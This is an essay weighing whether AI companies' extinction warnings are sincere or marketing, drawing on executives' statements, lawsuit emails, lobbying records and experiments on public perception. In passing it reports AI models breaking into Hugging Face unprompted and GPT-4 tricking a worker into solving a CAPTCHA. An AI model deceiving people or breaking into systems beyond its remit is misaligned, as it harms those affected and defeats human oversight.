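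Parts of this argument have aged badly. Bender said in the autumn of 2025 that the technology doesn't do what its makers claim, and within a year AI models had broken into Hugging Face without being told to. Hanna argued that doomers and boosters are often the same people, citing as evidence that the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which everyone may die, works at OpenAI. But that author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had resigned in 2024 because he thought the company wasn't ready for what it was building. Their objection to inevitability has held up better, and Jacob Coxon made the same one when he left Anthropic.

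The most specific evidence of hype comes from GPT-4's system card, in which OpenAI described how the model had tricked an online worker into solving a CAPTCHA. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) points out that OpenAI left out the prompts and human interventions that had helped the model. The omission made the model look more independent than it was, as a company that wanted to advertise it would prefer. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has since retold the story in nearly the same form. The labs' incident reports in 2026 were more candid about the role people had played. OpenAI admitted that it had made its models less likely to refuse hacking work, and Anthropic admitted that its own instructions had misinformed Claude about internet access.

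Other critics point to the companies' financial motives. Olson (2026), in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, wrote that fear is "the ultimate sales pitch", and noted that Altman and his peers had lately moved on from extinction to lost jobs. The jobs warning is the easiest to read as advertising, because employers who hear that AI can replace half their junior staff are also potential customers who would save those wages. Gary Marcus, an academic and longtime critic of AI hype, told AFP in June that the labs' talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", as The Star reported. He thought the promises to slow down were meant to calm a public backlash, and he could be right about that even if the danger is real.

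The accusation also comes from inside the industry. On the *Core Memory* podcast in April, Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. The same month, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and on keeping AI in the hands of a privileged few, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. The BBC also ran an article that month headlined "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them".

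In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Newport accuses the labs of "doom trolling". He argues that the warnings are a choice, because a company can build very useful products on generative AI without any fear of causing a catastrophe. This is true of a company that builds a tax assistant on an existing model, but much less clearly true of the handful of companies that train each new and stronger model, which issue nearly all of the warnings.

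### The case that they are honest

Coxon anticipated the charge of hype. In one of his resignation posts he wrote "This is not a marketing stunt", and added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. On his account, the public statements understate what the speakers believe. Axios gave his account some support, writing that its reporters had talked with dozens of people inside the labs for months and found them increasingly spooked.

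The journalist Garrison Lovely argued that if fear of extinction were good for the technology business, the richest technology companies should spread it, but in 2024 most of their leaders played it down. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about human-level AI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia may have gained more from the AI boom than any other, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Zuckerberg called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg didn't want legislators to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI, so he invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to ask him to tone down his warnings.

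This is good evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but weaker evidence about the particular labs that do warn. Microsoft and Amazon already had enormous businesses in 2014, which a frightening story could only disrupt. A new lab with no revenue has to persuade investors that its work will change the world, and the same story might help it do that. Lovely himself thinks OpenAI has gained more from the hype than anyone else, though he believes Altman meant what he said in 2015.

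Huang suggested that Amodei called AI frightening so that only Anthropic would get to build it. Amodei angrily denied this on the *Big Technology* podcast (Fortune, 2025), but his denial has almost no value as evidence, since someone who was exaggerating would also deny it.

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think the dispute misses the point. In an online supplement to the book, *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, they readily believe that chief executives are cynical and even accuse them of being two-faced. But they argue that "if discussing danger is profitable, that doesn't affect whether the danger is real", and that finding out whether AI might kill everyone requires studying how AI works and whether anybody can make it safe.

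They are right about that, with one reservation. Most people can't examine an unreleased model or follow the technical arguments, so they have to rely on testimony, and the speaker's motives matter when nobody can check the claims. The five tests below help judge how much weight to give that testimony.

### Did they voice the fear before they had a product?

Shane Legg warned about AI before his company had anything to sell. In 2011, a year after he co-founded DeepMind, an interviewer asked him how likely it was that badly made AI would wipe out humanity. Legg put the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He called AI "my number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. In 2023 he told TIME that he had forecast human-level AI by 2028 more than two decades earlier,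 while he was a software engineer, and that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had thought him "pretty crazy".

Legg also worried in 2011 that publicity might lead large companies and governments to panic in secret, which could start an arms race. Someone who wanted to use fear as advertising would be unlikely to mention that risk.

Altman's early fear is almost as well documented. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought a machine might get rid of people without being evil, simply because they were in the way of some other goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. Three months later he proposed an AI lab to Musk, so he may already have had the company in mind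 when he wrote the post.

An early statement shows what someone believed at the time, and Altman's emphasis has changed since then.

| Date | Where | What Altman said about the danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2015 | His blog | Probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence |
| May 16, 2023 | US Senate | AI could "go quite wrong"; he listed privacy, disinformation, cybersecurity and jobs, but not extinction |
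| May 30, 2023 | Public statement | Signed the sentence that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war |
| November 2023 | Interview | "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" |
| September 2024 | Blog essay | Did not mention extinction; the only harm he named was disruption to jobs |
| April 2026 | His blog | "The fear and anxiety about AI is justified" |

Altman mostly played down the dangers of AI in late 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI was growing fastest, and the company still reached a value of $852 billion by the spring of 2026. This counts against the simple version of the hype theory, that fear is OpenAI's main sales tool. It doesn't rule out that he tells each audience whatever suits the company at the time, since senators, customers and anxious members of the public want to hear different things. He may also just have changed his mind, more than once.

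### Do their private words match?

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, claiming they had abandoned the nonprofit mission he had funded. The lawsuit made public many of the founders' emails, and OpenAI published others in its own defense. *OpenAI Email Archives* collects them in order.

Altman and Musk also expressed fear of AI in private messages, where they weren't performing for the public. In June 2015 Altman told Musk that "safety should be a first-class requirement" of the new lab. In November he proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and suggested mentioning this rule in researchers' contracts. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because he dreaded what would happen if it won.

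But the founders also thought about how to use the fear. Altman had been preparing a letter calling for AI regulation, and in June 2015 he advised Musk that it should wait until the lab was under way. Altman could then publish it with a message such as "now that we are doing this, I've been thinking a lot" about what constraints the world needs. He expected more people to support it that way. So at least one early call for regulation was sincere, as far as anyone can tell, and timed to suit a launch.

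The emails about openness are less flattering, because OpenAI's private reason for sharing its research differed from its public one. OpenAI had told the public that it would share its research for the good of everyone. In January 2016 somebody whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that this could make AI more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever replied to the group that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI didn't completely hide the idea of becoming less open, though, because Brockman soon drafted an answer for *Wired* that said it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

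The founders doubted each other's motives too. During the 2017 talks about who would control the company, Brockman and Sutskever asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They said they couldn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. At the trial in 2026, Brockman testified that OpenAI's mission had been his number one priority, and the court also saw a private journal in which he had considered how best to make a billion dollars, according to Local News Matters. He could have wanted both, so the journal doesn't prove that his testimony was false, but it shows that the money was on his mind from early on.

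KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and that the judge accepted its advisory verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The court had to decide whether Altman and Brockman had wronged Musk, so the verdict did not settle whether anybody believed AI could cause extinction. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Could anything but profit steer AI?* that the trial had made clear that Musk and Altman both thought building AI would take enormous amounts of money. Anyone who thought so and also feared AI could seek a fortune for reasons he could consider noble.

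These emails are limited evidence because each side in a lawsuit publishes the messages that help its case, and most of the emails are about ten years old. They also don't cover Anthropic, which didn't exist yet. The best private evidence about Anthropic is the testimony of people who have worked there and the leaked draft bill, in which the company asked Congress for weaker rules than Amodei had requested in public.

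Legg told TIME that he often talked privately to job applicants about how soon human-level AI might arrive and what it might do, to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim, who became DeepMind's chief operating officer, said that these conversations made her worry about her children's future. Such a talk could flatter applicants by implying that the work is important, but it would still be an odd way to recruit people if Legg thought the danger was invented.

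### Do scientists without a stake agree?

Many people with no AI company to promote give similar warnings. Hinton and Bengio dismissed Legg's forecast for years and abruptly changed their minds in 2023, and neither had a lab of his own to promote. Bengio wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". Soares and Yudkowsky were warning about smarter-than-human AI before any of today's labs existed. They say they told Altman and Musk that founding OpenAI was foolish, and that they advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to build ever larger models. Lina Khan, who fought large technology companies as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the chance that AI will kill everyone at about 15%, which she called an optimistic guess.

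Everyone in this debate has some stake in it. Bengio now runs a nonprofit that raises money to build safe AI, and Soares and Yudkowsky have a book to sell. Among the skeptics, Yann LeCun had a stake when he worked for Meta. But professors don't gain shares worth billions by changing their minds, so the hype theory can't easily explain why Hinton and Bengio changed theirs.

Scientists also disagree about these warnings. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* called stories about existential risk unconstructive and urged people to discuss actual risks. *Big bang, low bar* replies that a disaster needs to be extremely unlikely before anyone can safely ignore it, and the larger the disaster, the more unlikely it has to be. Calling extinction hypothetical, as the editorial does, doesn't show that it is unlikely enough to ignore.

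This test mostly helps show whether the warning is true, and only indirectly whether the executives believe it. A chief executive could repeat a view he knows serious scientists hold, without believing it, because doing so is profitable. The scientists aren't fully independent of the labs either, since only the labs can see their unreleased models. When Anthropic says that its next model frightens its staff, Bengio can't check the claim any better than the public can.

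### Did the warnings cost the speakers anything?

Harm to the speaker is evidence of sincerity only if the speaker expected it. Altman's 2015 blog post about extinction did him no harm, and the 2023 statement did its signatories very little. By the summer of 2026 the labs could foresee harm to themselves. In September Axios described them as "in full panic" over how the public felt about AI. They feared that both parties would rush to slow or stop the technology before the election. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said the labs were in a "blind race to build a death machine first". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had been among the loudest advocates of beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and wanted guardrails.

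Some people had advised Anthropic to adopt a more cheerful tone for commercial reasons. In August, when the public was already hostile, Amodei rejected a "glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin", in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. He said that most people now find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive, and that the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". He thought that actually curing cancer would win back trust and that advertising wouldn't. Four weeks later he published his call for a slowdown.

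Dresser's memo also suggests that fear doesn't sell especially well. Dresser, OpenAI's head of revenue, told staff that "our positive message will win over time", which implies that she considered Anthropic's fearful message a weakness to exploit rather than a tactic to copy. But she had a reason to encourage her sales staff, and Anthropic was gaining customers quickly at the time.

The warnings have not cost Anthropic much. It disclosed in its prospectus, where it is legally liable for what it says, that its views on safety could bring political retaliation, and it then sold $81.3 billion of shares. Much of the damage from public fear also falls on the whole industry, including companies that never issued warnings, so a lab that warns the public can seem braver than it is. Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic, a larger sacrifice relative to his wealth than any chief executive has made.

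### Does their conduct match their words?

Critics usually ask why anyone would build a machine they think might kill everybody, or as Axios put it, "Then why are you racing to build it?" The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had already answered that somebody would build it anyway. Both sincere and insincere people could act on that belief, so we can't tell from the building alone whether the warnings are sincere.

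Lobbying is a better test. A law that binds all the American labs removes most of the excuse that a rival would just take over, though not the part about China. OpenAI has asked since 2023 for an international authority that could limit "the rate of growth in AI capability", according to AFP. On the actual laws in front of it, Platformer describes a very different record:

- It lobbied the European Union to weaken the AI Act.
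- It opposed California's SB 1047.
- While California was considering SB 53, it had a sheriff deliver a subpoena to the home of a nonprofit's advocate for the bill, in an inquiry into whether Musk was directing such groups.
- In 2026 it backed an Illinois bill that would protect it from liability for serious harm, as long as it hadn't caused the harm recklessly or on purpose and had published safety reports.

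The Illinois bill is the hardest to reconcile with the warnings. A company that expects its product to be safe has little need for protection from lawsuits, and one that fears a catastrophe is asking the victims to bear the cost. OpenAI could answer that lawsuits would punish it for accidents that even a careful company could not prevent. Platformer's writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, but the events he lists are public.

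Musk's conduct also fits his words poorly. In March 2023 he signed a letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful models, and that year he started xAI to train such models. Anthropic's record is more mixed. It supported binding state laws and has slowed its own research a little, but in February 2026 it moved some of its promises into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. AFP reported in June that OpenAI and Anthropic were each releasing a new model every four to six weeks.

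Bender and Hanna, quoted in Eye magazine, argue that people who care about the future of humanity ought to be working to cut carbon emissions, while AI companies use more and more energy. This is weak evidence that the warnings are insincere, because someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within ten years would naturally put climate change second, whether or not they were right about AI.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

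Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, told AFP that "the real danger is not in the future". She meant that AI is already eliminating jobs, spreading surveillance and concentrating power. Bender and Hanna begin their book with a Senate forum in late 2023 at which the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, asked everyone for their P(doom), the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. Hanna thinks this was the wrong question when people were already suffering from fake pornography and automated weapons targeting.

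Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies deliberately overwhelm the evidence of present harm with talk of future harm. He contrasts this new tactic with that of the American cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He notes that official American and European papers from 2016 and 2021 didn't list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement, then praised voluntary rules that the American companies had helped to write. He says she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

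The order of events fits his theory, but it also fits a simpler one, that ChatGPT's release in between gave officials a new reason to think about what stronger models might do. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned the strategy together and thinks they probably just saw that it worked. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute also argues that talk of danger keeps regulators away. David Sacks complains of the opposite, that it brings in regulators who then crush start-ups. These critics may be describing different kinds of rules, but if they disagree about the effect, they can't both cite it as proof of the motive.

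#### What the experiments found

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people, on whether extinction stories distract readers from AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned some participants to read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were in the next ten years, and how serious they would be.

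The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the ratings, compared with reading nothing. The three experiments ran in February with 3,000 Americans, in May with 3,000 Americans and Britons, and in June with 4,800 Americans.

| What people rated | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12, uncertain |
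| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, uncertain (May) | +0.07, uncertain |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline (May) | +0.11, uncertain |

The headlines made people take extinction more seriously, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Five of the six ratings in the table rose, though four of those increases were too uncertain to mean much.

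The fall of 0.42 in May is the only sign of distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would look significant by chance even if all were false. After they corrected for this, the May result fell just outside the usual threshold for significance. When they asked again in June, they found a small rise. Their June figures imply a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

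Participants in all the groups also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. In the 2026 polls, voters similarly ranked extinction far below their top concerns.

The experiments can't test the strongest version of Whittaker's and Hanna's complaint, which is that talk of extinction takes institutions' time away from present harms. A reader can worry about deepfakes and extinction at the same time, but a Senate forum has a fixed number of hours, and a newspaper has a fixed number of reporters. Nobody has measured what Schumer's forum would have discussed if P(doom) had never come up. State legislatures did act on both, passing many laws on matters such as chatbots and children in the same period as the three laws on frontier safety. Even if the warnings failed to distract the public, a company could still have made them for that purpose.

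### How a warning can be sincere and profitable

People who profit from AI can still be sincere when they warn about it, because expecting AI to be enormously powerful is a reason both to fear it and to start an AI company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 AI researchers expect very powerful AI soon, and half of them are afraid of it. Of the other 800, only 5% are afraid. Then 100 of the 140 frightened researchers expect very powerful AI soon, which gives them a reason to start a company too.

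| | Expect powerful AI | Don't expect it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Afraid | 100 | 40 | 140 (14%) |
| Start a lab | 60 | 8 | 68 |
| Start a lab and are afraid | 30 | 0.4 | about 30 (45%) |

Suppose 30% of the first group and 1% of the second start a lab, and that fear makes no difference to either rate. Then 45% of the founders are afraid, compared with 14% of all researchers, although nobody has lied or exaggerated. An investor who prefers founders with big expectations will fund the frightened ones more often than chance would suggest, even if she never asks about extinction.

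Founders can also deceive themselves. When the evidence could honestly be read as a reason either to stop or to continue carefully, a founder with billions of dollars at stake has a strong incentive to prefer the second reading. He can sincerely believe that the danger is real and also sincerely overrate his ability to manage it. If so, a lab's reassurances deserve the most suspicion. Labs usually warn about the technology while claiming to be the right people to build it, and they are asking for something only when they make that claim.

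A warning can also start out honest and become a habit because it works. Altman's draft letter on regulation is a small example of how this begins, since he seems to have believed it and also noticed when publishing it would be most useful.

### What a duty to disclose would require

So far, AI companies that call their technology dangerous have mostly chosen what to say, when, and to whom. Quanta Magazine compares system cards to the list of side effects in a drug commercial, except that drug makers have to include the list. A duty to disclose would take away the AI companies' choice. They would have to report embarrassing findings as well as impressive ones, and disclose people's part in a model's behavior, including the prompts that led to it.

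Under a duty to disclose, timing would matter as much as content. Google took four months to confirm its models' break-ins, while California's SB 53 allows 15 days to report a critical incident. A duty would also rule out giving different audiences different versions. If Altman thought in 2015 that AI was the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and still thought so in May 2023, the senators asking him how to regulate it were the people who most needed to hear that.

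People outside an AI company have to be able to check its warnings. Axios published warnings from Anthropic's staff but added that they were "impossible to validate or appraise". Outside experts with the kind of access that Amodei has offered could check one lab's warnings, but both they and the lab's employees would need the freedom to publish findings that the lab disliked.

Full publication can help criminals and make rival labs hurry. A regulator could instead receive reports on unreleased models in confidence, much as Anthropic's partners got the details of unfixed software flaws in April.

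A person who creates a danger normally owes other people more than information about it. A dam owner who warns the town below that the dam may burst has done something useful, but if he keeps filling the reservoir, the town will still want to know who gave him permission. To do more than warn, an AI lab would set out in advance which test results would make it stop, let someone else decide whether it had reached them, and accept liability for the damage if it went ahead. Altman suggested something close to the second step in 2015, when he wanted OpenAI's bylaws to require the board's consent for any release that might endanger humanity. Two of the five board seats he planned were for outsiders.
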